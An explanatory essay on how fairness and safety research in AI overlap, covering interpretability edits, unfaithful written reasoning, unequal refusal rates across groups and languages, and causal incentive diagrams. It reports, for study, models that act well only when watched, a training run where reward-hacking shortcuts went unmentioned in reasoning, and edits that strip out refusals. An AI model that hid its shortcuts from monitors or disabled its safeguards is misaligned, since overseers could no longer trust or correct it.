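A safety researcher would want to know how the network behaves in cases nobody has tested. The explanation about debt doesn't help, because it could be true of a sound network and also of one that had learned to follow the bank's rules only when a supervisor was likely to check. To tell them apart, the researcher could look for an internal signal that tracks whether anyone is checking, then change the signal and see whether the decision changes. Finding such a signal would alarm the bank but would be almost useless to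 the applicant, who could not verify the finding and still would not know whether her refusal was a mistake.

The law on explanations is meant to serve the applicant. In one Austrian case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* notes that the scoring company had to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but not reveal the algorithm. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that they must give specific reasons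 for a refusal, even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that explanations of complex models are good enough even for the applicant. They usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, the bank could just use the simple model. The simple model may also give the same answer as the complex one but compute it differently. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it analysed the COMPAS risk scores. Its journalists built a simple model of the scores in which race played a part, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The unequal error rates are real either way, but the remedy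 might depend on which explanation is correct.

Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. One example has three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on the data from Broward County, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their data, and few could tell whether it affected their score.

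A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule openly treats young men differently from young women, though a defendant can at least see this and object. A model with only three rules also has no room for a hidden goal, so a lender or court that can do its job with such a model serves both fairness and safety. But Rudin's case is strongest for structured data, such as criminal records or loan applications, where simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Nobody knows how to write a chatbot or a coding agent as a short list of rules, so researchers have to study the complex model itself.

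### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, began with a small language model, Pythia-70M, and trained a classifier on top of it to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore get every answer right by learning either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender. Marks and colleagues then corrected it without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

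1. *Split the model's activity into features.* Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers, and single entries in these lists rarely have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a much larger collection. Many of these patterns, called features, do have a recognisable meaning.
2. *Find the features that affect the answer.* The effect of a feature a on a biography x is m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x). Here m measures the classifier's error, and do(a = 0) means forcing the feature to zero. Calculating this exactly for every feature would take too long, so they used an approximation. It identified 67 influential features.
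3. *Read them.* For each feature, they looked at the passages that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
4. *Switch off the irrelevant features.* They set these to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original biased data to recover any lost accuracy.

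The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answer matches gender | Correct on profession in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
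| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Later work, using the same biographies, improved on the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) achieved accuracy similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, with fewer features and much less computing time.

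Marks and colleagues had a safety problem in mind as well as a fairness one. When developers train a model on human ratings, good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins the rater's approval may earn the same reward in every training example, just as classifying by gender and classifying by profession gave the same answer for every biography. The developers may have no examples that separate the two, perhaps because the task is too hard for people to judge. SHIFT might still help because it doesn't require such examples or advance knowledge of what the model has wrongly learned.

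The experiment is a good test of this idea because Marks and colleagues, unlike a developer facing a hidden goal, had the correct answers and could check whether the edit had worked. But it was much easier than the real problem. The model was tiny, and most people would recognise a feature for female-associated language, while a feature involved in deceiving a rater might not look suspicious. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and nobody can interpret that part.

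### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) worked with much larger models and a more realistic task. They asked language models whether to interview job candidates, using résumés that differed only in details indicating race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this kept the gap in interview rates between groups close to zero.

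The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, namely the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap for the model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

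They then edited the models' internal activity, which they could do only for the four models with openly available weights. For race, the method works like this:

1. Run the model on a set of artificial texts, some about white people and some about black people, and record the average activity for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the model's activity differs by race.
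3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activity to the halfway point.

In symbols, the edit replaces the activity v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the texts about white people average 4 on this scale and the texts about black people average 2, so that b is 3. One résumé might produce activity at 3.8 and another at 2.1. The edit moves both to 3 and leaves everything else about them unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every word at every layer.

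After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, most of whose students are black, or at Emory University, most of whose students are white. An employer who only deleted names would have missed this signal. The result also suggests that the models inferred race from the college, since Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using separate texts unrelated to colleges.

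After the edits, Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, while Gemma-3 12B's fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. The bias tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and typically lacked a detailed job description. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet cannot normally make such edits, so the developer would have to make them.

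Researchers already use the same type of edit on behaviour that matters for safety. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work that added a direction to make models more honest, and other work that removed one to stop models refusing requests. Someone could use the second edit to disable a safeguard. The method is also harder to use against hidden goals. Researchers can find the direction for race using texts that differ by race, which are easy to write, but to find the direction for a hidden goal they would need examples of the model pursuing it, which they would not have unless they had already discovered the goal.

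### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text often leaves out factors that changed the answer. If it were a reliable record of how the model reached its decision, it could serve both fairness and safety with little extra effort. A refused applicant could read it as an explanation, and a safety team could monitor it for signs of deception.

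Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Their explanations tended to leave out people's identity even though it affected the answers, and regularly cited people's behaviour whether or not it had much effect.

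Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its reasoning. One language model proposed factors that might affect a decision, and another wrote two versions of each application that differed only in the proposed factor. The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found at least one unmentioned bias in every model.

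In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, describing the same ratio as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. An applicant given the first explanation could waste months paying off debt that had not decided the outcome.

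The individual results need some caution because the effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval included zero. The rewritten applications may also have differed in unintended ways. But the pattern was consistent, since every unmentioned gender bias favoured women and every unmentioned racial bias favoured minorities.

Reasoning that mentions a factor isn't necessarily reliable either. Race and gender came up far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning than in that of the other models, and its reasoning about loan decisions sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such remarks as mentions, so their method would have missed a bias that the reasoning explicitly denied.

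Developers could try to fix written reasoning by penalising objectionable content, but this can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts were reward hacking, like the cleaning robot switching off its camera. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

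If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, and it did not involve discrimination. But an employer who penalised a hiring model for mentioning race would similarly risk losing evidence of its bias while the bias remained.

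A model's written reasoning is probably less useful for detecting bias than for detecting a complicated plan. Karvonen and Marks suggest that it may be more accurate on hard tasks, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. A model can prefer one résumé to another without any intermediate steps and then give a respectable reason. Sabotaging a large software project might take planning that is difficult to do without writing it down. At the start of Google's run, the model openly discussed almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. A safety team should therefore take an incriminating passage seriously, but neither it nor a fairness auditor should treat reasoning that looks innocent as proof that nothing is wrong.

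### Is interpretability a choice between the two?

Critics who want fairness and interpretability to come before long-term control often group the first two together. That ranking makes little sense for sparse autoencoders and concept editing, which are interpretability methods that could help with either fairness or control. The fairness benefits are better established so far. In the experiments on biographies and résumés, these methods greatly reduced measured bias, but their use against hidden goals is still mostly unproven.

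Safety researchers need interpretability methods more than fairness researchers do. An auditor who can guess which details of an application might matter can often detect bias without looking inside the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. With a deceptive system, the auditor may not know which details to vary, and good behaviour in a test may be part of the deception. In that case, the only trustworthy evidence may be inside the model.

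Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list transparency among the concerns that ethics and safety research share, but observe that the two fields study machine reasoning separately. Closer cooperation would help with shared tools, and fairness tasks with known answers are a good place to test methods meant to detect hidden goals. But it would not give someone who was refused a loan an explanation they can use. That takes accurate records, clear writing and a person with the authority to change the decision, and a laboratory could make great progress on detecting deception without providing any of them.

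## Can making a model safer make it less fair?

Safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs, can make the model less fair. It can protect some groups better than others or make the model less helpful to some users. Experiments have found both kinds of inequality, but the results vary so much between models that neither looks inevitable. Some kinds of further training have improved safety and fairness scores together.

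### Unequal protection from hate

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested whether language models refuse hateful requests equally often whichever group is targeted. They generated 43,961 requests for hateful text about 16 minority groups, in English and Portuguese, with about 2,000 for each group in each language. They designed the requests to get past a model's safeguards and gave them to 14 models. Three large models then classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and their majority verdict matched human judgement on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 answers.

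Within a single model, the share of safe answers varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. In English, the share was highest for black people, at 12 percentage points above the average for all groups, and lowest for disabled people, at 8 points below. The ranking was similar in Portuguese, but the differences were about half as large. The share was also high for Mexican people and low for Chinese people, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia.

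The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the requests about each group came from different hateful statements. If the statements about disabled people were subtler, models would have had more trouble recognising them as hateful. The two commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are also old, so the exact figures may not hold for current chatbots.

Larger models had wider gaps between groups. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave safe answers to 2% of the requests, and the model with 32 billion gave them to 16%. The standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since rates near zero can't differ much. But the standard deviation also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to almost two-fifths.

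Brito and colleagues describe the larger model as neglecting disabled people, for whom it gave safe answers only 7% or 8% of the time, compared with 31% for black people. The smaller model's rate was below 7% for almost every group, so disabled people gained some protection from the larger model, though much less than others did. Size alone does not determine how safe or fair a model is. Llama-3.2, with only 1 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 36% of the requests, and its rates varied slightly less between groups than those of the large Qwen3 model.

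Brito and colleagues then tried to improve this small Llama model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. In each pair, the worse answer was the model's own harmful output and the better one was a refusal from Gemini. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the share of safe answers to hateful requests about this group rose from 32% to 73%.

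This is good evidence that a model can extend protection to a group missing from its training, but weaker evidence about fairness, because a large gain for one group does not show that the gap between groups narrowed. Brito and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test harmless requests. A model that had learned to refuse any request mentioning a minority would therefore have scored well.

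### How an average can hide a loss

Developers often summarise safety as one average refusal rate, which can rise while protection for a particular group gets worse. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 hateful requests before and after a round of safety training.

| Target of the request | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 420 (70%) | 540 (90%) |
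| Group B | 300 | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) |
| Group C | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |
| All groups | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 830 (83%) |

The average has improved by 13 points, but the number of hateful texts about group C has risen from 30 to 50. The developer would notice this only by looking at each group separately or at the lowest rate, which has fallen from 70% to 50%. Counting each group equally would not reveal the problem, because the average of the three rates has also risen, from 70% to 73%.

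Raw refusal rates for each group can mislead too. Suppose 80% of the test prompts about one group are hateful and 40% of those about another. A model that refuses exactly the hateful prompts will refuse prompts about the first group twice as often, though it treats both groups alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusted for this and found gaps of at most 1.16% in Llama-3-8B and 2.16% in the European model Teuken, much smaller than those Brito and colleagues found. The size of the inequality therefore depends heavily on the prompts and may be largest when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards.

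### Who loses helpful answers?

Safety training can also worsen a model's answers to harmless requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because of the word "kill". Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested whether this effect differs by language. They translated 300 harmless prompts that look dangerous into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and gave them to four models.

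A second version of each model also answered, with its internal weights edited to remove its tendency to refuse, much as Karvonen and Marks removed the influence of race from hiring decisions. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. Native speakers of three languages checked about 100 judgements each and chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time, excluding ties.

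Yoon and colleagues define the *safety cost* in a language as how often the edited version wins. The table compares this cost in English with its average in the other five languages. It also gives the share of harmful answers on a separate test of dangerous requests, with the averages for the other languages calculated from their results.

| Model | Extra safety cost outside English | Same, for answers of similar length | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in other languages |
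|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 points | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 points | +8.0 points | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 points | −0.4 points | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 points | −5.9 points | 6.7% | 7.0% |

According to the abstract, users of other languages "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost", but this was true of only two of the four models, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. With those two, speakers of other languages were about as safe as English speakers but got less helpful answers. With Llama-3.3, the Safety Cost was almost equal across languages, but protection was unequal. Vietnamese speakers got harmful answers 16.2% of the time, twice as often as English speakers. With Qwen3, English speakers had the higher Safety Cost. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3's safeguards failing to engage in other languages, but its rates of harmful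 answers barely differ between languages.

The word "cost" may also mislead, because the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma-3 in both English and Thai. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the model scored 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, where 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful. Thai speakers therefore benefited less from safety training. The edit may also have damaged the model slightly, which would make safety training look better than it is.

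Yoon and colleagues checked whether such damage could explain the differences between languages. On prompts that should not trigger a safeguard, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared and Gemma-3's fell to 6.2 points, so the safeguards seem to cause most of the inequality. On the prompts closest to the boundary of what a model should answer, the inequality came mostly from refusals. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered but gave fewer practical steps and covered less of the subject.

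The most direct test had the opposite result. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, plus 20,000 ordinary examples for one version and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The version without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English but only 41.6% on average in four other languages. Adding safety data reduced helpfulness more for English speakers, probably because all the safety examples were in English. The test covered only one small model, but unlike the comparisons of edited models, it isolates the effect of adding safety data.

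### Refusals that bias tests discard

A model can also refuse to discuss some groups more often than others. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting someone a room, and the other asked what to do about cases such as a request for housing assistance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans in the first set and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered every prompt.

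Many bias tests would miss this difference because they discard refusals before scoring. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and tried seven scoring tools, including word lists and language models acting as judges. Most of the tools that could tell answers apart scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so North Koreans appeared to suffer less bias once the refusals were counted. One word list detected a disparity, but only because it included the word "can", which matched "I can't".

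The tools failed because each scored one answer at a time, and a difference in refusal rates only shows up across many answers. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in completed answers. An unequal refusal rate can go unnoticed in both fields, because safety tests record refusals but seldom compare them across groups, and bias tests often discard refusals.

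A refusal does not always harm the person it concerns. Half the prompts in the second set were about declining to help someone, and a model that refused them could be protecting that person. *VISTA* (2026) raises a similar difficulty with models that describe photographs. Qwen2-VL refused to answer questions about Asian people 50.8% of the time and about black people 35.4% of the time, often explaining that it should not judge by appearance. If the question invited a stereotype, the group with fewer refusals may have been worse off. Four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, which again suggests that the inequality depends on how developers train each model.

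### Safety filters and African American English

Safety measures affected groups unequally before chatbots existed. Websites have long used automated filters to find abusive posts, and these filters wrongly flag posts in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

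Developers also use such filters to clean the text a language model learns from, so the filters can affect the model before safety training begins. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Later in training, developers use reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. These were on average about 4% less accurate with text in African American English.

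*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could avoid openly racist statements and still be prejudiced against African American English. The study compared what language models associated with African Americans when a prompt mentioned race and when only the dialect suggested it. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes in the first case and negative ones in the second. The gap was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback.

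Safety training may therefore have taught these models what to say about race without changing the associations that the dialect triggered. Testing only with explicit mentions of race would have given a false impression of progress. But GPT-4 also differed from older models in size and training text, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap came from human feedback.

The prejudice persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated text in African American English as less professional than standard American English, and 18 rated it as more toxic. The average gap on the rating scale was 0.77 for professional tone and 0.09 for toxicity. All 19 also rated people who wrote in African American English as less employable, though the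 difference was not statistically significant for five of the models.

The way people use a model can make dialect bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, and found more bias when the models compared the tweets directly than when they rated them separately. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is asking for that kind of comparison.

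### When safety and fairness move together

Companies often adapt an existing model with a small amount of extra training, called fine-tuning. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning methods that save computation by changing only a small set of the numbers in a model. They fine-tuned four models on harmless conversations and analysed 235 of the resulting versions.

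They measured safety with 330 harmful requests, and fairness with 15,876 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In one BBQ question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The right answer to this ambiguous version is "unknown". In a second version, the text explains that the boy is afraid of failing and the girl wants harder work, so the right answer is the boy. The models started with these scores:

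| Model before fine-tuning | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct on ambiguous questions | Correct on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93.9% | 57% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | 28% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 95% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 66% | 83% |

The two safest models did worst on the ambiguous questions. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high refusal rate does not guarantee fairness.

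After fine-tuning, safety fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant, while accuracy on the BBQ fairness questions fell significantly. Versions that lost more safety usually lost more accuracy as well. Fine-tuning methods that add small trainable parts inside the model mostly preserved both safety and accuracy, while methods that add learned material to the prompt often reduced them. One of these prompt-based methods, P-Tuning, reduced safety in all 11 categories of harm.

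This correlation may mostly reflect general damage, since a model that has become worse at following instructions will probably refuse fewer harmful requests and answer more questions wrongly. Consistent with this, safety and accuracy were less closely related under the gentler methods and sometimes moved in opposite directions. Gemma also became more biased as it became safer, while Mistral became less biased. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that safety gains do not reliably carry over to fairness.

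Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a clearer joint improvement without aiming for one. They wanted GPT-4o to behave consistently in economic games, so they fine-tuned it on worked solutions to a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. One version was trained to maximise its own payoff, and another to weigh its own payoff equally with what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Each version learned from only 400 examples, none of which concerned hate, stereotypes or dangerous requests.

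Lu and colleagues then ran standard safety and bias tests. The fine-tuned model scored 0.84 for resisting attempts to defeat its safeguards, up from 0.22 for the original. It answered 97% of both ambiguous and clear BBQ questions correctly, the best result among the models they compared. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, answering 96% of them against 92% for the original.

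The result shows that safety and fairness scores can improve together, but the cause is uncertain. The training examples contained both step-by-step reasoning and economic preferences, and learning to reason more carefully might have helped with every test. Lu and colleagues did not check this by fine-tuning a comparison model on equally careful solutions to unrelated problems. Their safeguard test used only 100 harmful prompts, and they did not report results by target group, so the improved model could still have protected some groups much better than others.

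### What causes the differences?

Uneven training data is the most common explanation. Brito and colleagues suspect that models learn mainly from American debates, which discuss racism more than prejudice against disabled people. The smaller differences in Portuguese fit this idea, but for most of these models only the companies can check it against the training data. The result for Native Americans complicates the explanation, since the small model learned to protect them by training on examples about other groups. The evidence is better for language, because Yoon and colleagues changed the safety data themselves and found that helpfulness fell most in the language of that data. They did not train a third version on safety data balanced across languages, which would have shown whether balance removes the inequality.

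The people who rate examples can also introduce bias. Sap and colleagues told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Because the tweets were the same, the difference must have come from the raters' judgement. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate language attacking black people as toxic. These studies explain part of how bias enters the labels, but they do not measure how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from its raters, which also depends on its other training.

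Averaging could produce unequal protection even with perfect data and raters. If training rewards a model for its average result, a large gain for a common group can outweigh a loss for a rare one, as in the example with groups A, B and C. The arithmetic is certain, but averaging's contribution to real inequalities is presumed, because none of these experiments trained the same model twice, once to maximize the average result and once to maximize the result for its worst-served group.

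Even that comparison would depend on the measure. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) trained models to predict how different groups of people answer questions about their values. After training, the gap between groups in the share of exactly correct predictions narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in average error size widened. A developer who tracked only the share of correct predictions would have concluded that training made the model fairer.

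## How can one causal model describe both unfair and unsafe incentives?

A causal model can describe both unfair and unsafe incentives because both depend on what affects a system's decision and what the decision affects. A task creates an incentive for unfairness if race affects the decisions of every system that does the task as well as possible. It creates an unsafe incentive if a system can score higher by influencing something it should leave alone, such as a user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines both precisely and shows how to find them in a diagram of the task before anyone trains the system.

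In the first of two examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and wants accurate predictions that do not treat people differently because of their race or gender. In the second, an algorithm chooses posts for a user and receives a reward for each click, but its designers don't want it to manipulate the user. The numbers in both examples below are invented.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

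In a *structural causal model*, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, each variable has a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and a hidden factor. The hidden factors stand for everything the model leaves out, and all the model's randomness comes from them.

In the university example, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects their grade at university. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The hidden factors divide them as follows:

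| Hidden factor | What it means for the applicant | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| For school | Attends a good school in either group | 30% |
| | Attends a good school only if in group A | 40% |
| | Attends another school in either group | 30% |
| For grade | Gets a high grade after any school | 30% |
| | Gets a high grade only after a good school | 50% |
| | Gets a low grade after any school | 20% |

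The two factors are independent of each other and of race. The probability of having attended a good school is therefore 0.7 in group A (0.3 + 0.4) and 0.3 in group B. The probability of a high grade is 0.8 for students who attended a good school (0.3 + 0.5) and 0.3 for those who did not.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, follows Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of question about such a model:

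1. *Association.* What share of students with high grades went to a good school? Of all students, 55% get a high grade, and 40% went to a good school and get a high grade, so the answer is 73%.
2. *Intervention.* If the university simply gave everyone a high grade, what share of those students would have gone to a good school? The answer is 50%, the same as for all applicants, because a grade cannot change someone's earlier schooling. Pearl writes this intervention as do(grade = high). It replaces the rule for grades with a fixed value and leaves every other rule alone.
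3. *Counterfactual.* An applicant in group A went to a good school. How likely is it that they would have gone to one if they had been in group B? The known facts rule out the 30% of applicants who attend another school in either group. Of the other 70%, only 30 in 70 would attend a good school in group B, so the answer is 43%.

The counterfactual answer depends on the hidden factors, which the university cannot observe. If 70% of applicants would instead attend a good school only in group A and the other 30% only in group B, the probabilities of attending a good school would still be 0.7 and 0.3, but nobody from a good school in group A would have attended one in group B. The answer would fall from 43% to zero, even though all data on schools and grades would look the same. Carey notes that critics object to such questions because answering them requires assumptions that no experiment could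 test. Some scholars also object to treating race as a cause at all.

### Adding a decision and a reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of causes and effects that includes the choices of an agent, meaning any system that chooses between options. Each node is a chance node (an ordinary variable), a decision node (a choice the agent makes) or a utility node (something the agent tries to maximise). An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before choosing. Every other arrow represents a direct causal effect.

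The university's diagram has these arrows:

- race → school → grade → accuracy
- school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The university gives the predictor each applicant's school and gender but not their race. Gender has no effect on schooling or grades in this example.

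The decision has no rule until we add the agent's *policy*, which is a rule such as "predict a high grade for anyone from a good school". A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility. With a policy, the diagram and its rules form an ordinary structural causal model, so we can ask what would happen to the decision if an applicant's race were different.

Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues used them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it good at its task. Researchers have since applied the diagrams to language models. For example, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) includes a diagram in which a coding agent's decision about whether to run a script affects both helpfulness and safety.

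The definitions below cover a single decision. That is enough for a predictor, and also for an agent that acts many times if we treat its choice of an overall policy as one decision.

### Which information is worth having?

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. Carey gives the example of a player who wins one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. The player can expect half a point without seeing the coin and a full point after seeing it, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

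For the university's predictor, the applicant's school has value of information. Half the applicants come from good schools. If the predictor forecasts high grades for them and low grades for everyone else, it is right about 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 75% overall. Without knowing the school, its best policy is to predict high grades for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. The school's value of information is therefore 0.20. Gender has no value of information. Race also has none if the predictor already knows the school, because race affects grades only through schooling.

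We can often tell that a variable is worthless without knowing any probabilities, by tracing the paths that connect it to the utility. Information can travel along a path in either direction, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks it. Two rules decide whether a variable B blocks a path:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), B blocks the path if we know its value.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), B blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it affects.

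*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the second, less obvious rule with Pearl's example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. Normally, the owner learns nothing about burglars from news of an earthquake. But if the alarm has gone off, an earthquake would explain it, so the same news makes a burglary less likely.

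The graphical test for value of information treats the decision and the agent's other observations as known. With these known, a variable can have value of information only if an open path connects it to a utility that the decision affects. The path from the applicant's school through grade to accuracy is open because the predictor does not know the grade. The path from race to accuracy is blocked because it goes through the school, which the predictor knows. Every path from gender is also blocked.

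The test works because a variable with no open path is statistically independent of the utility once we know everything else. Its value then does not affect the expected utility of any option, so the best option stays the same. The converse is harder to prove, because a variable can carry information about the utility without changing which option is best. Everitt and colleagues proved that whenever there is an open path, some set of probabilities makes the variable worth observing.

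An open path therefore shows only that a variable *could* have value. Whether it does depends on the probabilities. Suppose the chance of a high grade after another school were 0.6 instead of 0.3. The predictor's best policy would then be to predict a high grade for everyone, and knowing the school would be worth nothing, though the diagram would be the same. The framework's other tests can likewise rule an incentive out, but can show only that one is possible.

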